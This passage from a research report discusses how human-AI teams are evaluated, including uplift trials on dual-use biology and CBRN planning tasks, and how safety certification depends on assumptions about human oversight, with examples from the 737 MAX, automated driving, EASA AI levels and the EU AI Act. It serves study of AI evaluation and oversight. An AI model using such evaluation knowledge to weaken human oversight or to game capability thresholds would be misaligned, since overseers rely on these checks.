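where K is the computing budget and L is minutes of human time. The human's solo score is then fᵢ(0, L) and the AI's is fᵢ(K, 0). Organisers can also report what an extra minute of human time is worth. Suppose the team in the 100-case example scores 88 when the person spends 100 minutes, and would score 90 with 200 minutes. Each extra minute adds 0.02 correct answers. If a larger computing budget would also raise the score to 90 and costs less than 100 minutes of a radiologist's time, the hospital should spend its money on computing.

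### Whether tests steer development

Kulveit and colleagues observe that researchers usually call a problem solved when an AI working alone beats a human baseline. Developers who pursue that goal build systems that replace people. A machine-alone test with a fixed input gives no credit for asking a useful question, because nobody is there to answer it. A team test could reward an AI for asking one, for expressing uncertainty, or for explaining an answer so that a person can check it.

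Benchmarks probably influence research, but commercial demand does too. A company that can sell a replacement for staff has a reason to build one whatever the leaderboards measure. A team score can also rise without better cooperation. If a developer raised the AI's solo score from 85 to 95, a person who copied every answer would bring the team's score to 95.

Rewarding synergy would create a worse incentive. If the developer weakened the AI so that it scored 80 alone while the team still scored 88, synergy would rise from 3 to 8 even though nobody was better off. A safer target is the team's score for a fixed amount of human time, plus a measure of what people can do afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing people without AI on a separate set of problems before and after they work with it. A coding assistant that did everything for its users would gain nothing on that part of the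 test.

### Abilities and risks that arise in use

There is some evidence that testing a machine alone misses effects that matter to a team's performance. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others in which making an AI more accurate could lower the team's performance, because people found a complex model's behaviour harder to predict. They also cite a study by Chen and Chan of creative work with language models, in which the model helped in one role and hurt in another, though its solo score would be the same in both. Non-experts who used the model for feedback on their own writing came closer to experts' quality, while experts who let it write the main draft did worse because its text anchored their thinking.

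Kulveit and colleagues point out that tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon already test a human-AI team. They believe that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate such risks.

The strongest objection to testing the team is that, as AI improves, people may add little or even make the team's results worse. In the 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger member. A team test of a very strong AI may therefore measure people's mistakes more than the AI's abilities, and could underestimate a risk as easily as a test of the AI alone.

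This is a good reason not to use a team test to find the most an AI can do. Teams are still worth testing, because a hospital needs to know whether its radiologists are making the AI's results worse.

### Cost, recruitment and delay

Kulveit and colleagues propose a first team test that uses real bug reports from open-source software. Programmers would work on the reports alone, with an AI in real time, or with an AI that works separately and hands over its results. The AI would also work on the reports alone. The organisers would record how many bugs each arrangement fixed, how long this took, and whether people were right to accept or overrule the AI's suggestions.

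Such tests need not be prohibitively expensive. Paying an engineer $200 an hour to spend an hour on each of 50 tasks would cost $10,000 in wages for each model tested. The Stanford page suggests hiring crowd workers, comparing models inside products that people already use, and running competitions for human-AI teams. Kulveit and colleagues would save full tests with people for systems close to release, and use machine-alone tests and simulated people only for earlier screening.

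The result also depends on who takes part, which is a harder problem. In the 100-case example, the same AI gave the novice three times as much uplift as it gave the expert. Kulveit and colleagues recommend standard methods, such as testing the same people with and without AI and describing the participants clearly. They also want to measure people's skill at working with AI, because differences in that skill could distort comparisons.

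These methods make a result easier to interpret, but evaluators still have to decide which people to test. A company selling software to hospitals should test radiologists, while a government worried about misuse by amateurs should test amateurs. A leaderboard is fair only if similar people work with every model, because a company that chose its own participants might win by recruiting better ones.

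Time is the most serious obstacle to testing the team. A computer can run a machine-alone test on the day a model is ready. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that a trial with people doing practical work can take months to plan and run. By then the developer may have replaced the model. The claim that team tests are manageable is therefore convincing for short computer tasks and for occasional checks before release, but not for testing each version of a model on work that takes people weeks.

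### What machine-alone tests do well

Some AI systems will work with no human present, and for them the machine-alone score measures the capability that matters. Including a person in the test could hide the system's failures, because the person might correct them. Kulveit and colleagues agree that self-driving cars need thorough testing on their own, although other drivers share the road and some designs rely on the person inside to take over, which complicates certification.

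Researchers can also repeat a machine-alone test thousands of times, which makes the result much more precise. If the true success rate is near 50 per cent, 10,000 independent attempts on representative cases give a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, compared with 8 points for 150 attempts. Most human trials are too small to detect a small improvement between two versions of a model.

Even these tests involve human choices, because somebody writes the instructions, selects the tools and decides how many retries to allow. An AI that fails with one set of tools may succeed with another. But testers can set these choices in advance and keep them the same for every model, which they can't do with a person's attention or mood.

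### Neither a ceiling nor a floor

In the 100-case example, the AI working alone always scores 85, but the team's score depends on how the person settles the 25 cases in which only one member is right.

| What the person does when they disagree | Team's score |
|---|---|
| Always chooses correctly | 95 |
| Keeps 6 of their own 10 right answers and takes 12 of the AI's 15 | 88 |
| Copies the AI every time | 85 |
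| Keeps 6 of their own 10 right answers and takes 8 of the AI's 15 | 84 |
| Always chooses wrongly | 70 |

The team can therefore score higher or lower than the machine alone. The range of possible team scores would be wider if the person also changed answers that both members agreed on. The CentaurEval results showed that a very low machine-alone score is no more informative about the team's score.

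A team could match the AI's score by copying its answers, as long as copying is possible and the person is willing. The AI's 85 is therefore a lower bound on what the team could score, though the team's actual score may be lower. In misuse, an attacker who trusts the AI can use its full ability at once if the dangerous product is text or code, but if the task requires manual skill, there may be nothing to copy.

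### Thresholds for dangerous capability

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that tie the release of a model to thresholds of dangerous capability. Many of these thresholds are about uplift to a person. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes the 2025 wording of several. OpenAI promised to track whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, where "counterfactual" means compared with what the same novices could do without the model. Anthropic's threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

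Other thresholds are about autonomous action, meaning what the AI can do without human help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) mentions thresholds for "automating expert-level work". It criticizes many thresholds of both kinds for not specifying whether the person in the comparison already uses AI. If experts score 80 alone and 88 with last year's model, a new model that scores 85 alone beats the experts only if they are tested without AI.

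An uplift threshold requires comparing people with and without the model, while an autonomy threshold requires testing the model alone. A model may cross one threshold without crossing the other. For example, a model that can't complete an attack by itself might supply the one step that an attacker was missing. A skilled attacker, however, might gain little from a model that can carry out a whole attack, if the attacker could already do so. Developers who use a machine-alone score to judge uplift could therefore underestimate or overestimate it.

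Average uplift can also understate a danger. Suppose 1,000 people attempt something harmful and an AI raises each one's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. The average gain is only 0.4 percentage points, but the expected number of successes rises from one to five.

### Comparing people, AI and both

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every study of harmful uplift have at least three arms. In the first, people work without AI but with search engines and other ordinary tools. In the second, the AI works alone. In the third, people work with the AI through the kind of interface they would use in practice. The AI-alone arm helps show whether people contributed anything or only passed on the AI's output.

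Their main measure is the uplift ratio,

U = score of people with AI / score of people alone.

U is the team's score divided by the human's solo score, while the synergy ratio is the team's score divided by the better of the two solo scores. If novices score 60 alone and 84 with an AI that scores 85 alone, U is 1.4 and the synergy ratio is 0.99. The novices do much better with the AI, but the team does slightly worse than the AI alone.

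The ratio of the success rate with AI to the success rate without it is easy to compare across studies, but it is unstable when the rate without AI is low. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that people can now do something they previously couldn't. But if none of 20 people succeed without AI and one of 20 succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite even though the true success rate without AI could be as high as 14 per cent. Studies should therefore report both success rates as well as the ratio.

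The evidence from earlier research is weak. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists nine public evaluations of models on harmful tasks, mostly by the companies that made the models. Four give no sample size, and data were released for only one. The reported ratios range from 0.94 to 2.5, but they are hard to compare because the tasks and scoring differ so much.

Researchers also can't ethically ask people to build weapons, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating tasks on features such as complexity and the expertise they need, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. This would help, but researchers would still have to assume that their findings carry over from the most dangerous task they may study to the one they worry about.

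To keep up with new models, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a statistical formula to predict uplift from machine-alone scores and occasionally checking the predictions with human trials. Nine studies with different tasks are far too few to fit such a formula reliably. The formula would also be least reliable for a model much better than any in the earlier trials, which is the case that matters most.

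### How a randomised trial can mislead

Randomly assigning who gets the AI prevents the most motivated people from all choosing it, but it does not prevent every problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines for running such trials and describes threats to them, several of which are specific to AI.

Contamination occurs when people in the comparison group secretly use AI. Suppose 40 per cent of people succeed without AI and 60 per cent with it. If a quarter of the comparison group uses it anyway, that group's success rate rises to 45 per cent and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 15. Contamination is becoming harder to avoid because people increasingly dislike working without AI. METR reported in February 2026 that 30 to 50 per cent of the developers it surveyed were holding back some tasks from its study because they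 didn't want to do them without AI. If AI helps most on those tasks, the study will underestimate uplift.

The developer may also update the model during a trial, so that early and late participants use different systems. Participants may not resemble the people the study is meant to describe. The outcome may be a poor measure of the skill, for example if judges give higher marks to the fluent prose that AI produces.

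Finally, a trial may be too small. The guidelines recommend claiming a new effect only when the p-value is below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05. That requires about 70 per cent more participants for the same 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, so they would keep the 0.05 threshold and recruit enough people to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern.

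The stricter standard suits a company that wants to advertise its AI's benefits. For a danger threshold, Vaccaro and colleagues are right that the burden should be on showing safety. They recommend that researchers who find no significant difference should test whether the effect lies within limits set in advance, instead of concluding that there was no effect.

### A trial of practical work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial on practical laboratory work than earlier ones. The researchers gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a set of laboratory tasks without instruction, randomly assigning 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI, and the assessors did not know who had used it. Participants attended an average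 of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours across all participants.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed three linked tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The estimated ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

So few people succeeded that the trial could not have reliably detected a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

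The trial is more informative about very large effects. Its interval excludes a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example of the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. A twofold increase is compatible with the data. Whether the result is reassuring therefore depends on how large an increase would be dangerous, which a trial can't determine.

Other results suggest that the AI helped somewhat. On one task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, though these results are not independent, because anyone who reached a late step had passed the earlier ones. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with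 an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Participants who used the AI more were no more likely to succeed on the one task where the researchers could check this. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

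The trial had no AI-alone arm, and could hardly have had one, because a language model can't do the practical work by itself. The trial therefore measures uplift but not synergy.

### A large gain on written tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Novices answered biology questions and did programming tasks from eight sets of tests, with AI or with the internet alone. Accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and more than 17 per cent with it.

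The paper describes people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5 per cent accuracy, the odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18 per cent, so accuracy rose about three and a half times.

Only part of the study was properly randomised. Ten people answered most of the question sets, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed order. Another 47, all with programming experience, did the longer tasks, usually one each. Comparing the same ten people under both conditions removes the effect of many individual differences, but ten is a small sample of the people who might use an AI.

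Zhang and colleagues also compared the novices with experts who had no AI. The novices with AI did better on three of the four test sets where this comparison was possible. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the result doesn't mean the novices had become more capable than experts in general.

On most of the test sets, the best AI alone did better than the novices using AI. On one set of molecular biology questions, the AI alone scored 0.49 and the assisted novices scored 0.25. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, the best AI alone scored 0.21 and the assisted novices scored 0.28. Using the AI-only score to predict the team's score would therefore have given too high an estimate on the molecular biology questions and too low an estimate on Humanity's Last Exam.

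The two trials used several of the same models, so differences between models probably don't explain why one found a large effect and the other did not. On a written question, a correct answer from the AI completes the task, whereas in practical work people still have to recognise good advice, carry it out and notice when something has gone wrong. The computer-based study also collected many answers from some participants, which made an effect easier to detect.

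Another trial suggests that good AI output does not guarantee uplift, even when the task is only to write a plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study for Amazon in which non-experts wrote plans for imaginary attacks and experts graded them without knowing who had used AI. Some plans written with AI were rated as highly as an expert's for the quality of their instructions. But the study confirmed a material increase over public tools in only one of the four CBRN domains, the radiological one.

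One group in that study planned without AI on the first day and revised the plan with AI on the second. No group revised its plan without AI, so any improvement could have come partly from having a second day. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem in their other comparison, between people who had AI from the start and people who did not have it on the first day.

Very small trials can't settle whether AI helps people complete a task. In a study by Romero-Severson and colleagues, three of five people with AI completed a practical task on their first attempt, compared with one of five without it. If the AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still appear about one time in four. The researchers conclude that such studies should focus on describing how people use AI and where they get stuck.

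### What the trials do not show about current models

Both larger trials tested models from 2025, and companies have released much stronger ones since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do. Some obstacles they saw, such as incorrect technical answers from the AI, are likely to shrink as models improve, but others, such as people's difficulty learning a manual skill from text, may change more slowly. Their trial is therefore not evidence that a current model would fail to help a novice with practical work.

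The positive result may not carry over either. Stronger models could increase uplift on written questions, and people with another year of practice may get more out of them. The comparison group's results could also change, for example if ordinary websites came to contain more of what an AI would have told them. A right answer on a test also doesn't show that someone could act on it. Only a new trial could measure the uplift from a current model, and that model might be out of date by the time the results are published.

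### Tracking the gap over time

Some researchers want to forecast full automation by tracking team scores and machine-alone scores together. Each time a new model appeared, testers would give the same kind of tasks to the model alone and to people using it. As long as the team scores higher, people are still adding something. If the gap shrinks steadily, testers can estimate from the trend when it will disappear. In chess, teams of people and programs kept an advantage over programs alone for some years after programs could beat the best players, but had lost it by about 2017.

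A related method is to compare people using the current model with people using the next one, so nobody has to work without AI. This is useful when few professionals are still willing to work without it, or when their unaided skills have faded. However, it measures what the new model adds for people who already use AI, not the total uplift from AI.

Forecasts from such data would be very uncertain. Suppose the team leads by 12 points in one year, 8 in the next and 4 in the third. A straight line through these leads reaches zero a year later. But if the last lead was really 8 points, the line from the first year to the third falls by only 2 points a year and takes another four years to reach zero. A trial with a hundred people could easily be off by 4 points.

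A gap of zero could also have different causes. The person might change nothing, or might correct the AI in six cases and change its right answers to wrong ones in six others. In the second case, better training or a better interface could restore the gap, so testers should record reliance patterns along with the scores.

A gap of zero on a test also would not mean that a whole occupation could do without people. Test tasks have a clear goal and a way to check the result, and somebody has already chosen them. In programming, people who no longer improve the AI's code might still decide what the software should do.

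## What safety certification assumes about the human

Certification is a formal finding by an authority or accredited body that a system meets stated safety requirements. Manufacturers generally need it before ordinary customers have used the product, so the safety argument depends partly on predictions about those customers. Each prediction is a kind of automation assumption, a premise about which tasks the machine does alone and how well the human does the rest. A common example is that a person will notice a failure and correct it in time.

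### From an assumed response to a design requirement

A safety assessment begins with a list of ways a system could fail. Engineers describe the likely effect of each failure and rate its severity, which determines how often the failure may happen. For large aircraft, *AC 25.1309-1B*, the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses roughly these limits.

| Rating | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average rate |
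|---|---|---|
| Major | more work for the crew, or less control over the aircraft | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | a crew too overloaded to do its job reliably | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

Engineers make an assumption about the human when they describe a failure's effect. Suppose a motor in the tail can push an aircraft's nose down without any command. If the pilots will always correct this within seconds, the effect is some extra work, and the failure is rated major. If they might not, the effect could be a crash, and the failure is rated catastrophic. The catastrophic rating makes the failure's allowed probability 10,000 times lower. It also means that no single fault may cause the failure, so a designer who could otherwise have relied on one sensor would need at least two.

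Engineers usually assume that the crew either will or won't respond, without giving the response a probability, and this can hide a large risk. If the motor fails once in 100,000 hours and one crew in ten does not recover, the fault destroys an aircraft once in a million hours, a thousand times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures. To stay within the limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail to recover.

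A safety assessment can err by assuming a person will respond in a way they can't, which makes a failure look less severe than it is. It can also err by leaving out a person whose actions matter. For example, a factory might certify a robot as fully automatic and forget the worker who reaches in to clear jams and could be injured by the robot.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of relying too heavily on people. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed the safety of a new function on the aircraft and compared Boeing's assumptions with what three crews did.

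The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their redesigned housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and an angle-of-attack sensor gave a high enough reading, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser in the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

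Boeing assessed a failure in which MCAS activated by mistake and moved the stabiliser as far as it could, and rated it "major" for normal flight. For this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and would immediately adjust the stabiliser to relieve the force on the control column. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure and cut the power to the stabiliser motor.

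Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. In its flight-test guide, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that a pilot would take "immediate action" to reduce the control forces. A regulator who checked only whether Boeing had followed the guidance would have missed the problem.

Boeing tested its assumptions with pilots in a simulator. It made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column become heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate any of the faults that could cause this movement, such as a false sensor reading. When it extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots evaluated the failure in the simulator again, and its rating stayed the same.

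In service, a false reading activated MCAS and also disrupted the crew's warnings and instruments. Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook, which normally warns of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected the movement, and MCAS activated again. Extending the flaps stopped it for almost two minutes. Once the flaps were up again, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

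A different crew had encountered the same false reading on the aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, the captain cut the power to the stabiliser motor. He restored it, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut it again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right one shortly after take-off. The crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but it was already out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The flight data showed two brief electric adjustments about half a minute before impact, which suggests that the power was back on. Five seconds later the stabiliser pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. A safety assessment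 that assumes the crew will follow the right procedure therefore also has to cover whether they can keep following it and what happens if they undo a step.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how simultaneous alerts could affect the pilots' response. The pilots in the simulator had one clear problem, while the accident crews had a stall warning, unreliable instruments and a moving stabiliser, each of which pointed to a different procedure. The NTSB also cited research showing that competing alerts can narrow attention and delay the right action. It compared the accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a succession of failure messages did not help the crew identify a blocked airspeed sensor.

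One crew's landing shows that recovery was possible, but it is not enough reason to blame the two crews who crashed. The "major" rating required nearly every trained crew to respond promptly, and even the crew that landed went through several movements before cutting the power. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would fail, and the NTSB was relying on preliminary accident reports. The flights are still strong evidence against an assumption that was supposed to hold almost every time.

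The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to review every 737 MAX assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to unintended movements of the flight controls. The review should consider all the alerts that might accompany each fault, and Boeing should change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The NTSB wanted other manufacturers of large aircraft to do the same, and the FAA to alert foreign regulators. It also recommended that the FAA develop proper methods for checking assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules. The last recommendations were that the FAA set standards for tools that show a crew which problem to deal with first, and then require aircraft to have them.

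### What has changed since 2019

Boeing's redesign of MCAS, which the FAA approved in November 2020, relies less on the pilots. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree strongly. It acts only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. This kind of remedy is more dependable because it removes most of the need for the pilots to respond perfectly.

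Changing the general rules has taken longer. A US law passed in December 2020 told the FAA to require safety assessments that consider realistic pilot response times. In August 2024 the agency published *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revision of its rules for large aircraft. Much of the revision brought US rules closer to European ones and had been under discussion long before the accidents. The accompanying guidance has sections on justifying assumptions and on flight crew actions. Manufacturers may still assume a correct pilot response where they can justify doing so.

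Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* reports that the FAA aimed to revise its guidance on pilot reaction times in failure scenarios by the end of 2025, more than six years after the NTSB's recommendations. The agency was also developing a process to ensure that its engineers learn when a manufacturer changes a safety assessment. This matters for functions like MCAS, which changed considerably during development.

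### Drivers as a safety measure

The car industry explicitly includes the human response in its hazard ratings. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic failures in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard for the severity of the injuries, how often the driving situation occurs, and controllability, meaning how likely the people involved are to avoid harm. Together these ratings give a safety integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. For a failure that could kill someone in a common driving situation, the level depends on controllability.

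| Class | People expected to avoid harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | practically everyone | none |
| C1 | at least 99% | B |
| C2 | 90 to 99% | C |
| C3 | fewer than 90% | D |

Optimistic assumptions about drivers therefore save the manufacturer work, but they are hard to check. Under the standard's guidance, a test in which all of 20 drivers succeed can support C2. Such a test shows with 95 per cent confidence only that at least about 86 per cent of drivers would succeed. At the same confidence level, showing 90 per cent would take 29 successes out of 29, and 99 per cent would take 299 out of 299. According to the guidance, a test for C1 may not be feasible, so manufacturers may have to support this more optimistic claim with expert judgement.

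Automated driving changes what the driver should be doing when a failure occurs. SAE J3016, the standard classification, has levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road throughout. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver may stop watching but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car can bring itself to a safe stop without help, and at Level 5 it can do so wherever a person could drive.

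J3016 only defines these terms, so it does not specify how much time a driver should get to take over or show whether real drivers can do what each level requires. Level 2 may demand the most of drivers, because they have to keep watching a system that rarely fails. Bainbridge thought people could not do this for more than about half an hour.

UN Regulation No. 157 sets requirements for the Level 3 takeover. It covers automated lane-keeping on motorways and similar roads, originally at up to 60 km/h and since January 2023 at up to 130 km/h. The car must monitor whether the driver is available, using at least two signs such as eye movements or use of the controls. If it can't confirm this within 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and after at most another 15 seconds it must ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car normally waits at least ten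 seconds before it begins to slow down and stop. For a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it.

Ten seconds can be compared with the takeover times measured in a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. Twenty-six drivers used an automated car on a simulated motorway, once while monitoring it and once while reading a magazine, until it asked them to take over. No emergency was approaching, so they could take as long as they liked. The median time was about 4.5 seconds after monitoring the car and about 6 seconds after reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. In the earlier studies that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, most of which involved urgent takeovers, the average was about 3 seconds.

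The comparison between the two conditions is fairly convincing because the same drivers took part in both. Since they were under no time pressure, the test also showed a spread in takeover times that an emergency would have hidden. The slowest drivers might well have hurried if necessary, but a driver who grabs the wheel quickly may still not know what the traffic is doing. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and more than 900 metres in 26 seconds.

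Ten seconds would therefore have been enough for the typical driver in this experiment but not for the slowest. Regulation No. 157 allows for slow drivers by requiring the car to stop if nobody takes over. This is much safer than relying on every driver to respond as fast as the average one, although stopping in a motorway lane has its own risks. The UN forum that writes these rules planned to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026.

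### Europe's levels for AI in aviation

European regulators are writing rules for AI that may advise pilots and air traffic controllers or act on their behalf. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sorts this AI into four levels by how it shares the work with the person. A blog post on the agency's latest proposals, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes how the levels are subdivided. The last column of this table lists what a manufacturer would need to show about the person for each arrangement to be safe.

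| Level | What the AI does | What must hold for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0, information automation | gathers and analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision | nothing in real time, since nobody uses the output directly |
| 1A and 1B, assistance | improves what the person perceives, or helps them choose | they understand the output and know when to doubt it |
| 2A, cooperation | acts automatically towards the person's goal, under their oversight | they notice a wrong action and can override it in time |
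| 2B, collaboration | pursues a shared goal with the person | as for 2A, and both have the same picture of the situation |
| 3A, advanced automation | has full authority, with a remote person who can step in | they receive an alert and can understand the situation quickly enough to act |
| 3B, advanced automation | has full authority with no person involved | nobody needs to step in |

Evidence about the person does not become steadily less important as the AI takes over more of the work. At Level 3A, someone who has not been paying attention may have to understand a failure within seconds, like the driver of a Level 3 car. Level 1 leaves every decision with the person, but this does not guarantee safety. The clinical datasets discussed earlier used this arrangement, and the clinicians often kept wrong answers when the AI had the right one.

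EASA recognises that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the person's role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, how the system handles alerts, explanations and overrides, and who remains responsible when automation is advanced. Asking the first question about MCAS and insisting on realistic alerts in the simulator might have exposed the weak assumption.

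Formal rules are at an early stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal prepares the industry for requirements at Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases this work on Concept Paper Issue 02, the agency's 2024 guidance for those two levels.

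Level 3 appears in the proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which was published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August. The Concept Paper is not binding. Level 3 covers operations in which the human end user may be "either remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two kinds of oversight for such operations. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system replaces the human monitor, and the manufacturer would have to show that this system catches the errors a person would have caught.

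The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, currently opposes giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argues that human operators must remain the only decision-makers. The association is right that someone must be able to understand and correct the system. But requiring pilots to make every decision would not ensure this, because a pilot can formally make a decision without having time to question the AI's advice.

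EASA told Halldale that its proposal would not allow AI systems to keep learning in service. Manufacturers would train them beforehand and introduce updates through a controlled process. The certified AI would stay the same between updates, but the pilots' behaviour can change. After a thousand flights without an error, a crew may check the AI less often than the crews in the certification tests did. Evidence about the human therefore goes out of date sooner than evidence about the software, and the operator needs to keep collecting it.

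EASA proposes that a tool used by an approved organisation may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Suppose an AI examines photographs of an aircraft for cracks and an inspector then checks each crack it has marked. This check would not catch a crack the AI missed. Unless the inspector also searches the unmarked areas, the verification is not full, and exempting the tool would be a mistake.

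### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under the seventh, when a person is involved in using the model, developers should emphasize the performance of the human-AI team rather than the model in isolation, and consider whether people can interpret the output.

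The principle supports testing the team, and some types of device already undergo such tests. For programs that mark possible abnormalities on scans, FDA guidance describes studies in which doctors read the same cases with and without the program. These studies measure uplift directly, so the manufacturer does not have to assume that accurate marks will lead to accurate diagnoses. But the principle is not binding, and it does not specify how well the team must perform. A manufacturer that had studied the team properly might satisfy it even if the team scored 84 and the AI alone scored 85.

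Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closer to a general legal duty by requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

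These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as certain recruitment systems, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Aviation follows a separate route, in which EASA is using NPA 2025-07 to bring the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into aviation rules.

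Article 14 requires more than a human signature, and its list of abilities resembles the conditions for meaningful human control described earlier. Its main weakness is that it sets no response time and no rate at which the overseer must catch errors. Overseers can also know about automation bias without resisting it. A recruiter could complete a course on it, have a button for rejecting the AI's ranking, and still accept every ranking because there are 400 applications to process by Friday. The employer could test whether the oversight works by adding some rankings with known errors and counting how many the recruiter corrects.

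### Autonomy certificates for AI agents

The rules so far cover particular industries, but a general-purpose AI agent may both book travel and edit a company's database. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose certifying how independently such an agent may act. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treat it as something developers choose separately from the agent's ability. Each of their five levels corresponds to a different role for the user.

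| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | operator | the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| L2 | collaborator | both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
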